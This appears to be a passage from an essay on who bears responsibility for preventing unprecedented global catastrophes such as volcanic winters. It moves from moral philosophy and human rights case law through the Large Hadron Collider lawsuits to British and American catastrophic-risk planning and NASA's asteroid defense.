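In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asked who should help someone in need when several people or states could. His answer was whoever has a special connection to the person or the problem. According to a thesis by Dzah, a later version of the theory has six such connections: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, "outcome responsibility" (for the results of one's choices, even blameless ones), capacity, community and benefit.

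The most useful grounds for assigning a duty to prevent a disaster are causing the risk, being able to reduce it, and benefiting from it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another ground, holding an office. A ship's captain is responsible for the passengers' safety because that is the captain's job, whatever causes the danger.

| Ground for the duty | Who would have it for a very large eruption | Main difficulty |
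|---|---|---|
| Causing the risk | Nobody, though a ban on grain exports could make a famine worse | Covers only the harm that people add |
| Being able to reduce it | Rich states and large grain exporters | Several qualify, and each can wait for the others |
| Holding an office | Observatories for warnings, governments for their own people | No office covers the world's food supply |
| Benefiting | Everyone who saves money because food stocks are small | Includes nearly all buyers of food |

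The most familiar reason for giving someone a duty to prevent a harm is that they caused the risk, and this works fairly well for climate change. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, reports that the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, the European Union and Britain together another 22%, and India around 3%. Governments argue about what follows from these shares, but responsibility for a volcanic eruption couldn't be divided this way at all, because every country's share would be zero.

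Some of the harm after an eruption would still come from people's choices. A government that banned grain exports might not know whether the ban had starved anyone abroad. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) considers what people owe when they are unsure whether they contributed to a severe deprivation, and looks to the rules courts use for uncertain evidence, such as who has to prove what. Such rules could help decide how much of a famine was due to an export ban, but they could not identify anyone responsible for the eruption itself.

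The ability to help is a more promising basis for this duty, because it doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong yet. The strongest swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest duty to save a drowning child. But Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, explains Miller's objection that capacity mixes up how effective the help would be with how much it would burden the helper. After an eruption, one country might be able to ship grain fastest but be short of it at home, while another has plenty but is a month's voyage away.

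Capacity depends on more than wealth. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (Sienknecht and Vetterlein, 2023) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which could distribute condoms in very remote parts of Africa at little cost to itself. A shipping line might similarly be able to help at little cost after an eruption.

Miller offers no formula for cases in which the grounds conflict. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes his view that "there is no algorithm" and that people have to rely on their intuitions. Most people have reasonable intuitions about drowning children because they know what pulling someone out of the water involves. They probably have none about how Canada and Australia should divide the work of feeding a billion strangers. In an earlier article, *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities* (2002), Brooks objected that the theory might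 excuse a state that had caused the harm, and that no international mechanism makes the chosen state help. The first objection doesn't apply to an eruption, since no state causes it, but the lack of a mechanism would matter a great deal.

Miller was also writing about people who are already suffering. Before a disaster, nobody has caused the harm or profited from it, so only capacity and office remain as grounds for assigning a duty. This weakens Sundaram and Mani's claim that duty-bearers are almost impossible to name without past cases, because a government can already know that it has grain reserves, satellites or a health ministry.

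Sienknecht and Vetterlein observe that debates about global problems tend to return to the search for a guilty party, and stall when there isn't one. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted a kind of responsibility that avoids this, one that "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results" (quoted by Erck in *Taking responsibility responsibly*). Young had lasting social injustice in mind, but the idea suits eruptions at least as well.

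### A right with nobody to claim it from

Knowing who could help doesn't tell us who has a duty to do so. In *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005) and earlier work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes between rights that others can respect by refraining from an action and rights to receive something. Everyone can respect the right not to be tortured by not torturing anyone, so the duty clearly falls on everyone. A right to food requires somebody to grow the food, pay for it and deliver it. O'Neill argues that until an institution assigns those tasks, a hungry person has nobody to claim the food from and the right is incomplete.

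Sienknecht and Vetterlein describe responsibility as a relation between someone who has a duty, someone who is owed it, and an authority that can judge whether the duty-bearer has fulfilled it. If people had a right to protection from a volcanic winter, those owed help after an eruption would include the hungry, who would be easy to find. But Rhodes and Kemp found no global body with a mandate for very large eruptions, so it would be unclear who owed the hungry food and who could rule on their complaint.

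The economist Amartya Sen replied to this kind of argument in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004). He argued that a right can exist before anyone has worked out who must do what, because everyone in a position to help has some reason to consider doing so. One way to help is to set up institutions to divide the work. This seems right as ethics, since a starving family's claim to food surely doesn't depend on whether governments once signed an agreement to share grain. O'Neill is more useful on what happens in practice, because no official has a budget or a deadline for a duty that falls on everybody.

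### When many people contribute a little

Responsibility is hard to trace even inside one government. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is often difficult to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses this problem alongside Philip Pettit's later "problem of no hands", where an organisation is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is.

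Many people would play a part in a famine that followed a volcanic eruption. Suppose ten exporting countries could cover a world grain shortage if each sold a tenth of the missing grain, but all ten banned exports. Each government could truthfully say that its own grain alone would not have prevented the famine. Within each government, the volcanologists would have issued their warnings, the agriculture ministry would have looked after its farmers, and the finance ministry would have refused to pay for reserves that nobody had ever needed.

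Braham and van Hees think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. The grain example supports their view, because a tenth of the missing grain would still have fed a tenth of the people. When contributions add up like this, each government is responsible for its own share. Responsibility is harder to divide for something like a warning system, which fails completely if any one part fails.

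### What a government ought to have known

Judges have to decide such questions, and they usually begin with foreseeability, meaning what the defendant could have expected to happen. European human rights law has an unusually clear test. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as a duty to protect people as well as a ban on killing them.

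The test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, and after months of disturbing behaviour he shot and wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The court ruled that a government violates the right to life if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to particular people and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that this duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The family lost on this point because the judges found no stage at which the police should have known that lives were in immediate danger.

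In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the court applied similar reasoning to an industrial danger and ruled against Turkey. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years before.

*Budayeva v Russia* (2008) extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000 and killed at least eight people. The area had a long history of mudslides. One had damaged a dam the year before, and officials had not repaired it, although specialists had asked them to. The judges ruled against Russia too, but said that governments deserve more leeway over natural events than over dangerous industries. They expected the most from a government when the hazard was clearly identifiable, especially when it was a "recurring calamity" in an inhabited area.

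A duty to prepare for a very large eruption would be hard to establish under almost every part of this test. An eruption that happens on average once in 625 years has about a 0.16% chance of happening in any one year, so the risk is hard to call immediate. Storing enough food for several failed harvests might well count as a disproportionate burden. The convention also mainly protects people within a state's own jurisdiction, so it would give little protection to a family in Africa who went hungry because a European government had kept its grain.

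"Real" is also hard to define. In *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, Placani and Broadhead describe a common view of probability as how often something happens within a chosen group, such as diabetes among men over 60. For a harm that has never happened, the frequency is zero or there is no group to count. Another view treats probability as a person's degree of belief, but beliefs vary, and a judge would have to decide whose to use.

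The law therefore more readily imposes a duty to prevent harms that have a precedent, although it doesn't strictly require one. The Istanbul experts' report was enough to show what officials should have known, without an earlier disaster at the same tip, though methane was a familiar danger at rubbish tips in general. In 2024 the Strasbourg court went further and, relying heavily on scientific projections, ruled that Switzerland had violated the convention by doing too little about climate change. A good enough forecast can take the place of a precedent, but few hazards have anything like the decades of international research behind climate forecasts.

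A test that depends on knowledge could also reward ignorance. British health officials wrote in 2016 that a pandemic might kill millions, and a lawyer could use that document against them. A ministry that had never studied the risk would have no such document. The words "ought to have known" are meant to prevent this, but a court can apply them only if it can say what a competent ministry would have found out, which is often disputed when the harm has no precedent.

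### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked several courts to prevent a harm with no precedent, the destruction of the Earth. No court ruled on whether the physicists' safety argument was sound.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii. The collider is on the border between France and Switzerland, so they concentrated on the American government, which had helped to pay for it. They argued that officials should have assessed its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that also governed the reviews of Class 9 reactor accidents.

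That September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because the American role was too small for the act to apply. Judge Helen Gillmor did not ridicule the claim. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) quotes her comment that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. Anyone who sues in an American federal court must show an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that Wagner had not shown such an injury. The court wrote, "Speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact" (Symmetry, *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). Zyga's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by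 US court* (2010) reports that the judges also held that the United States didn't control the collider, so the American government would not have caused any injury.

A woman in Germany went to court over the Large Hadron Collider, relying on her constitutional right to life. Germany is a member of CERN, which runs the collider, and she wanted the government to make CERN limit the energy of the experiments to a "harmless amount", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. The lower courts refused in 2008. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), ruled her complaint inadmissible because she had not explained coherently how the damage would happen. The judges added that the size of the supposed damage did not excuse her from showing at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the end of the world.

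According to an OpEdNews article by the collider's critics, a judge in Cologne was more sympathetic in 2011 and suggested that the government hold a conference on the collider's safety, but did not order one.

Two other attempts failed more quickly. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. According to Johnson, the Strasbourg court sent an e-mail refusing to halt the launch and gave no reasons. But Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* notes that a complaint about the right to life was still pending.

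Two of these obstacles had nothing to do with precedent. CERN was immune in one country, and another country's government didn't control it. The American rule on injury is more of a problem for unprecedented harms, because a plaintiff who must wait until the fear is no longer speculative may wait too long. The German standard is more reasonable. It was not impossible to meet, because physicists had described conceivable links before arguing against them.

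The German court was also willing to act on a future harm when the evidence was good. In 2021 it ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) cites the ruling as an affirmation of the rights of future generations.

### How could a judge have decided?

Johnson argues that American judges could have stopped the collider if they had ever reached the question of its safety. But judges rarely ban something merely because it is risky. A driver who is careless all day and hits nobody owes no damages, and regulators usually deal with dangerous activities before anyone goes to court. Johnson suggests that if a worldwide safety agency for accelerators existed and the collider broke its rules, a ban would be easy to obtain.

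One exception is a 1946 case about a Kentucky coal mine that might bring a mountainside down on a railway. The odds of a slide hitting a train were low, but the federal appeals court still sided with the railway, because "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The judges needed little persuading that landslides can kill people on trains, so the case is less useful as a precedent for black holes than it first appears.

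A judge deciding on a temporary ban can compare the hardship to each side and ask whether the case raises serious questions. If one side's hardship is the loss of the Earth, the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. Few judges could follow the physics well enough to tell. Johnson thinks expert witnesses would be of limited help, because they would all be worried about either their careers or their lives.

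Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the question. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had applied it to the earlier collider in New York State. He valued a life at $50,000, because people pay very little to avoid tiny risks, and doubled the total to allow for future generations. He put the chance of a disaster at one in 10 million a year for ten years. Johnson then replaced two of the inputs with values he considered just as reasonable.

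| | Posner | With Johnson's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Construction and operation | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from a disaster | $0.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Net benefit | –$0.1 billion | +$0.95 billion |

Small changes turn a loss into a substantial gain. (Johnson's own result is 1.1 billion dollars, apparently because he left out the doubling for future generations.) He also shows that counting every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable puts the loss at nearly 4 × 10²⁴ dollars, which is so large that, at Posner's probability, no collider could ever be worth building.

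So Johnson wants judges to examine the scientists and their reasoning instead of the physics. They would ask four questions:

- Is the theory behind the safety claim new, or still in dispute?
- Might the calculations or data contain mistakes?
- Could groupthink or similar habits have led people to overlook a danger?
- Did careers, money or ambition influence the conclusion?

Judges could handle these questions, because they already assess the honesty of witnesses and the procedures of companies. Johnson's preliminary view was unfavourable to CERN. Since 1999, physicists had twice given up their main argument for dismissing the black-hole danger, and all five members of CERN's safety group were from its own theory division. He was undecided about whether a court should stop the machine.

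Most large, cutting-edge science projects would do badly on this test, because they normally involve new theories and ambitious people, and an opponent could always point to these. Johnson recognises that frivolous objectors could manipulate judges into halting any experiment too complicated for a layperson to understand. His four questions would work better as grounds for ordering an independent safety review than for imposing a ban.

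### Harm across borders

Courts have more law to apply when one state harms another. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. International lawyers have used this and later cases to develop a general duty to prevent significant harm to other countries' environments. It is a duty of "due diligence", so a state has to make a proper effort but does not break the law merely because harm occurs.

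On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign by Vanuatu. The judges unanimously held that states must use the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this standard is strict. Governments should act on the best available science, regulate private companies and assess the effects of risky activities. A state might break international law by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them.

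In the opinion, the judges also rejected some governments' argument that nobody could single out one state's contribution to a problem that every country had helped to cause. They said that scientists can estimate each state's share of emissions, and that a state is still responsible even if others are too. They expected more of states with greater means. Jones explains that governments had accepted a similar principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", in the 1992 climate convention.

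Much of this would carry over to an unprecedented harm that begins with a human activity. The court treated both the likelihood and the severity of a harm as relevant, and a state can breach its duty of effort before anything has gone wrong. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, drafted articles covering activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Careless experiments on a dangerous virus, licensed by a government, would fit that description even if no laboratory had ever started a global catastrophe.

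An eruption would not fit, because it isn't an activity and the state where it happens has done nothing wrong. That state probably has to warn its neighbours if it expects an eruption. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. But a duty to warn wouldn't oblige anyone to share food, and a ban on grain exports is hard to describe as environmental harm.

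The climate opinion also depends on evidence that other hazards lack. Scientists have measured emissions and temperatures for decades, and nearly every government has accepted their main findings. For a danger that only a few specialists believe in, "the best available science" may be a handful of disputed papers. States seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct link between the wrongful act and their losses, which they can't do before the losses occur. The opinion is not binding, although much of the law it describes is.

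Parts of climate change have no precedent in human history either. In the Global Challenges Foundation's report, the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit discusses tipping points such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. These could take centuries to unfold but depend on decisions governments make now. She calls for institutions that can detect early warnings and "act before certainty". This is good advice, but she does not say which institution should act on which warning.

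### A duty to find out

Governments can have a duty to investigate a danger and prepare for it even if it has never occurred. This is the best answer to the claim that nobody can name the duty-bearers, because the duty belongs to whoever already holds the relevant office. An energy ministry, for example, doesn't need to know how likely a year-long blackout is before it studies what would happen in one. It only needs responsibility for the grid and a plausible account of how such a blackout could occur. Theories that can't easily explain who has a duty to prevent harm from an eruption can much more easily explain who has a duty to study the danger.

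The law on foreseeability also implies such a duty, since it makes no sense to say that officials ought to have known something unless they were obliged to find out. The Strasbourg court came close to stating this for natural disasters in *M. Özel v Turkey* (2015), a case about an earthquake. The judges said that governments can't prevent earthquakes, so their duty is mainly to strengthen their capacity to deal with them. The same reasoning would apply to a volcanic winter.

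International judges have been more explicit about human activities. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that states must assess an industrial project in advance if it might do significant harm across a border. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the UN's maritime tribunal advised that a state sponsoring deep-sea mining would fail in its duty if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks", even where scientific evidence was still insufficient. For natural hazards, the International Law Commission's 2016 draft articles on disasters would require every state to assess its risks and prepare for them. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the draft into a treaty by the end of 2027.

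A study is cheap enough that uncertainty is a poor excuse for not doing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study costs $5 million and has a one in 100 chance of leading to a change that saves 1,000 lives. On average it would save ten lives at $500,000 each, far less than the $10 million that American agencies commonly consider worth paying to save one life. The same reasoning can justify preparations that would be useful in several disasters, such as plans for rationing food.

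This duty has to be limited because people can imagine more disasters than anyone could study. The German court's requirement of a conceivable link is a sensible minimum, but a ministry could reasonably require more before an expensive investigation, such as a mechanism that independent specialists take seriously. Neither standard covers dangers that nobody has thought of. A health ministry can't have a duty to investigate a disease mechanism that biologists haven't discovered, although it can keep looking for outbreaks that don't match any known disease.

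Investigation can also become a way to avoid acting, as it did at Fukushima, where managers were still waiting for further study of their tsunami estimate when the wave arrived. An organisation that studies its own hazard may be too easily satisfied by its own findings, as Johnson suspected CERN was. Some research, such as work on dangerous viruses, is itself risky.

Enforcement is weaker still. A citizen who sued a ministry for never studying volcanic winters would probably meet the same objection Wagner did, that the injury was speculative. The omission might become known only through an inquiry after the disaster, if one was held.

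The duty is also less clear beyond national borders. Britain's agriculture ministry would be the obvious body to work out how the country could feed itself through three bad harvests. Nobody has a clear mandate to do the same for the world. As a result, each importing country could complete a careful study that relied on buying the same grain as the others.

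## What happens when a government names someone responsible in advance?

A government can make someone responsible for a risk without first settling philosophical questions about duty. Britain assigns each of its national risks to one ministry. In 2022 the US Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk as a whole. NASA has an office that deals only with asteroids and comets. That office has produced the most results, partly because its job is the easiest of the three.

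### One ministry for each risk

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the British government, chooses a lead government department for each risk. It usually picks the ministry that handles policy on the risk and has expertise in it, according to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. The health department was the lead for pandemics long before Covid-19, so Britain had no difficulty naming who was responsible.

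When the pandemic arrived, however, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took over coordinating the response. The health department kept the lead on preparing for pandemics. Hallett concluded that this model was "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-system emergencies, which need the whole of government, and gave four reasons.

One problem was that the government assigns a risk to a single department even when the effects would spread far beyond that department's field. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the inquiry that no single department could "own" such a risk. Another problem was the workload, since the lead department would have to coordinate every other ministry while still doing its ordinary work.

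Hallett also said the health department lacks the authority to settle disputes with other departments. If health officials wanted new facilities at the border to keep out disease, the Home Office would have to build them, and the foreign and trade ministries might reasonably object. If health officials wanted to pay people to stay at home, the Treasury might object to the cost. Her remaining reason was that these emergencies cross the borders between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the lead has to be able to work with all four governments.

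The lack of authority is the most serious of these problems. More staff would ease the workload but would not let a health secretary overrule the Treasury.

Assigning responsibility in advance also didn't ensure that anyone asked the right questions. Emma Reed, a senior health official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Public Health England, the agency below her department, had nine teams supporting its emergency work, including one each for training, exercises and mathematical modelling. Hallett found that they did not together provide a permanent capacity to respond to a large health emergency. Much of this failure came from the fixation on influenza, and a different lead department might have had the same fixation.

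Northern Ireland's health department was the lead department for pandemics. It had no minister between January 2017 and January 2020 because the parties had stopped sharing power. Civil servants kept the department running, but they could not introduce new laws or use powers reserved for ministers. The department remained the lead for pandemics throughout, although nobody in it could make the largest decisions.

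In February 2022 an internal government review found that the model had had only "mixed success". It tended to stall in new kinds of crisis that didn't clearly belong to one department. Departments were sometimes "reluctant to take responsibility", and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Harms without precedent are especially likely to cause this problem, because no department will have dealt with them before.

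Hallett recommended abolishing the lead department model for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would take charge of preparations, check what other ministries had done and refer unresolved problems to a committee of senior ministers. She also wanted Parliament to create an independent body to examine the country's preparations. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that she called this last proposal the most important of her ten recommendations.

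### Why ministers kept the model

The UK Government (2025) replied that the ministry with day-to-day responsibility for a sector understands it best and already has the necessary contacts and powers. It would keep the model even for catastrophic risks, with a larger role for the Cabinet Office. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd January 2025* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that the centre of government should play a lead role in emergencies such as pandemics, but that the model still had value for smaller ones. The minister's statement made the government's position sound closer to Hallett's than it was.

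In a letter dated 19 March 2025, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Hallett welcomed several improvements, including a new committee of ministers and a programme of national exercises. But she wrote that they had not fundamentally changed the central systems. She detected "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action", and said it was unclear what the Cabinet Office's greater role would involve.

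In a fuller answer in July, the UK government said that the Cabinet Office "now co-leads each whole-system risk". It co-chairs several boards that oversee catastrophic risks and has written an internal plan for each risk, with thresholds for when it would take over the response. The government argued that moving the whole job to the centre of government would duplicate the ministries' work and leave outsiders unsure whom to deal with.

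This argument about expertise is reasonable, because the energy ministry knows the grid companies and a Cabinet Office team planning for a national blackout would need its help. But Hallett wanted ministries to keep planning, with one body having the authority to make them do it properly. Under joint leadership, each leader can blame the other for a bad plan, which is a small-scale version of the problem of many hands.

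The thresholds are an improvement, because officials in a crisis can lose days arguing about who is in charge. But they are only indicative, and the prime minister still decides when the centre takes over.

The reforms also do more for response than for preparation. Ministers cite the UK Government's crisis handbook, *The Amber Book*, as evidence of the Cabinet Office's stronger role. The April 2025 edition was the first update in more than a decade, according to Markson (2025), in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. But the handbook concentrates on the response stage, and the Cabinet Office already led the response in 2020. Hallett's complaint was mainly about the years before. The government says the Cabinet Office now also helps to sponsor planning for each whole-system risk, with a particular focus on how a response would work.

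### What Britain had done by late 2026

The model was still in use when the UK Government (2026) reported on its progress in July. Several of the promised changes were late.

| Promise | First date given | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Internal plans for each catastrophic risk | None | Complete by July 2025 |
| A statement of what lead departments must do | End of 2025 | Due between October and December 2026 |
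| Expert panels to examine plans for whole-system risks | At work from April 2026 | Pilot held in December 2025; full programme not yet launched in July 2026 |
| Review of the method for assessing national risks | To begin in late 2025 | Under way, with changes from 2027 |

The most revealing item is the late statement of duties, which would set minimum standards for each lead department, from identifying a risk to recovering from it. The government had already postponed it to autumn 2026, and *Progress report September 2026* (UK Government, 2026) then listed it for the final quarter of the year. Britain has therefore had named leads for years without an up-to-date account of what each must do.

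The expert panels replace the independent body that Hallett wanted. People from outside government will chair them, and ministers have promised to publish their findings where security allows. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) confirms that Scotland took part in the pilot and was still discussing the wider programme with the UK Government in July. The panels could do useful work, but the Cabinet Office, which set up the programme, is one of the bodies whose plans they will examine. Because the programme was not created by law, a minister who disliked the panels' findings could end it without asking Parliament.

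Ministers have only partly carried out another of Hallett's recommendations. She wanted the prime minister or a deputy to chair the ministerial committee on resilience. The government gave the chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, and in 2025 declared the recommendation closed. The Cabinet Office has also reorganised the officials below the committee, splitting its emergency planning unit in 2022 into one team for long-term resilience and another for crises, then merging the two again in 2025.

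Testing has improved. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the government's own assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. But officials still measured those capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so the exercise couldn't show what would happen in a more severe emergency.

The government also assigns lead departments through policy rather than law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 puts legal duties on local responders such as councils and the emergency services, but it doesn't make a ministry answer in court for failing to plan for its assigned risk. A review of the Act is due to report in March 2027. So far, naming a lead has helped most clearly after the event, because Hallett knew which department to ask for its plans.

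### A duty to assess everything

A list of separate risks leaves a gap, since nobody has to consider a danger that isn't on it or how the dangers add up. The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is meant to fill that gap. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters promoted it, and Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

The Act defines global catastrophic risk by the harm to human civilisation, as RAND later did. Because the definition has no death threshold, officials don't have to argue about whether a risk meets a threshold such as 10%, but they do have to decide how much harm is enough to count. The Act separately defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

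It gives the duty to two named officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters. They must consult other departments and experts, then report to Congress. The first report was due within a year, with another every ten years. Congress asked for:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
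- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten years
- an explanation of what prevents a better assessment, and how to overcome it

These terms address several failures described earlier. An official can't leave out a threat merely because it is very unlikely, as the reactor regulators did with Class 9 accidents, and a department can't say that catastrophes on this scale are somebody else's responsibility. The ten-year interval is the weak point, because a new technology could go from a laboratory curiosity to a serious danger in that time. Britain updates its national assessment several times a year.

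### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND for the analysis. Willis and colleagues published their assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. It covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, severe pandemics (both natural and engineered), rapid and severe climate change, and artificial intelligence.

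Willis and colleagues reviewed the existing research on each hazard and assessed how likely it was, what harm it could do, how the risk might change over the next decade and how good the evidence was. As well as deaths, they considered possible damage to ecosystems and to the stability of societies. Stating the quality of the evidence separately is good practice, because readers could otherwise give an expert's guess about a future weapon the same weight as a calculation of an asteroid's orbit.

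Willis and colleagues' main finding was that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. Human activity caused the increase, through nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Asteroids and volcanoes were not becoming more dangerous. They also stressed that the hazards can interact, and that several of them depend on how well countries cooperate.

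This partly answers Sundaram and Mani's doubt about recognition. The American government has now commissioned and received an assessment of hazards in their extreme form, which most governments have not done. But an outside contractor did the analysis, and it mostly brought together research that specialists already knew. A member of Congress can learn from the assessment that the risk from pandemics is rising, but not whether officials at the health department have changed any plans as a result.

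Congress also asked for more precision than anyone can provide. An estimate of total risk over 30 years would have to combine a fairly good figure for asteroids with very uncertain ones for war and new technology, and the uncertain figures would dominate the total. Much of the assessment is therefore a judgement in words, which is less likely to mislead than a number.

### The annexes and FEMA

Besides an assessment, the Act requires Homeland Security and FEMA to add an annex to each of the federal government's main interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for looking after the population in a catastrophe. The strategy must cover basic needs, cooperation with states and private companies, and help from allied countries. It must also encourage households and towns to prepare to manage without government relief. Within a year of adding the annex, the department must test the strategy in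 a national exercise.

It is unclear whether the annexes exist. If they don't, the exercise isn't overdue, because its deadline depends on them. A department can therefore put off testing the plan indefinitely by not finishing it. Congress could have prevented this by giving the exercise a fixed date.

In January 2025 President Trump set up a council to review FEMA, and he later spoke of weaning states off it. An executive order in March 2025 called for states, local governments and individuals to take on more of the preparation for disasters. FEMA lost more than 2,000 staff in the first half of that year and had several acting heads. The council's work continued into 2026, which left the agency's future role uncertain for a long time.

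None of this repealed the 2022 Act, and only Congress can do that. The March 2025 order even called for a national risk register, which could help with the assessment. Moving work to the states may also make sense for ordinary floods and storms, since state officials know their own roads and hospitals.

It makes much less sense for a global catastrophe, when every state could need help at once. If a volcanic winter ruined harvests in most of the country, 50 governors would compete for the same grain. The annexes are supposed to cover this kind of emergency, and writing them takes experienced planners. As in Northern Ireland, a body can keep a legal duty after losing much of its ability to carry it out.

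### How asteroids got an office

American work on asteroids began with a much narrower instruction. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress on a goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. An impact by one of these could cause a global catastrophe. NASA reached the goal a few years late, in about 2011.

In 2005 Congress expanded the search and told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, and by the mid-2020s astronomers had found fewer than half. Congress had not provided enough money to meet the target. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search, is due for launch by 2028.

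In 2014 NASA's inspector general criticised how the agency ran its planetary defence work. The budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years, but a single official was managing a loose collection of projects with few clear milestones. NASA responded in January 2016 by creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which pays for surveys, issues warnings and coordinates plans with other agencies. NASA therefore made a named office responsible only after the work had started, because an auditor had noticed that nobody was properly in charge.

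An asteroid survey can reduce the risk of a catastrophic impact just by finding asteroids. Suppose a globally catastrophic asteroid hits once in 500,000 years on average, which is a one in 5,000 chance per century. If astronomers find 95% of such asteroids and none is on course to hit, the remaining risk comes only from the other 5%, and the chance falls to one in 100,000. Finding every volcano wouldn't have the same effect, because volcanologists still couldn't say which ones will be quiet for the next century.

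### The DART test

NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a pair because telescopes could time the smaller asteroid's orbit before and after the impact, and so measure a tiny change in its speed.

The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, when NASA had defined success as at least 73 seconds. The change in speed is roughly

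Δv = β × m × v / M

where m and v are the mass and speed of the spacecraft, M is the mass of the asteroid, and β measures the extra push from debris thrown backwards by the impact. DART weighed about 580 kilograms and arrived at 6.1 kilometres per second, and Dimorphos weighs around 4.3 billion kilograms. Without debris (β = 1), the change would have been 0.8 millimetres per second. The actual change was about 2.7, so the debris more than tripled the effect.

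That is still a very small push. If a lone asteroid of this size received it ten years before an impact, it would end up about 2,500 kilometres off course, well short of the Earth's radius of 6,400. Multiplying the change in speed by ten years gives only about 850 kilometres, but the real shift is around three times as large because each trip around the Sun also takes a different time, and the difference builds up. DART showed that the method works, but one such spacecraft could prevent a direct hit only with about 25 years' warning, which is why the surveys are so important.

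### The response to 2024 YR4

The international warning network had its first serious test with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres across and could have hit Earth in December 2032. The network had agreed in advance to issue a warning for any object larger than 10 metres whose chance of impact passed 1%, and it did so in January 2025. The space agencies' advisory group had its own threshold for considering a mission, which also included a minimum size of 50 metres.

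The estimated chance then rose to about 3% in February before falling almost to zero. This pattern is normal, though the rise looked alarming. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long on the day of the possible impact. The Earth covers about 12,700 kilometres of that line, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

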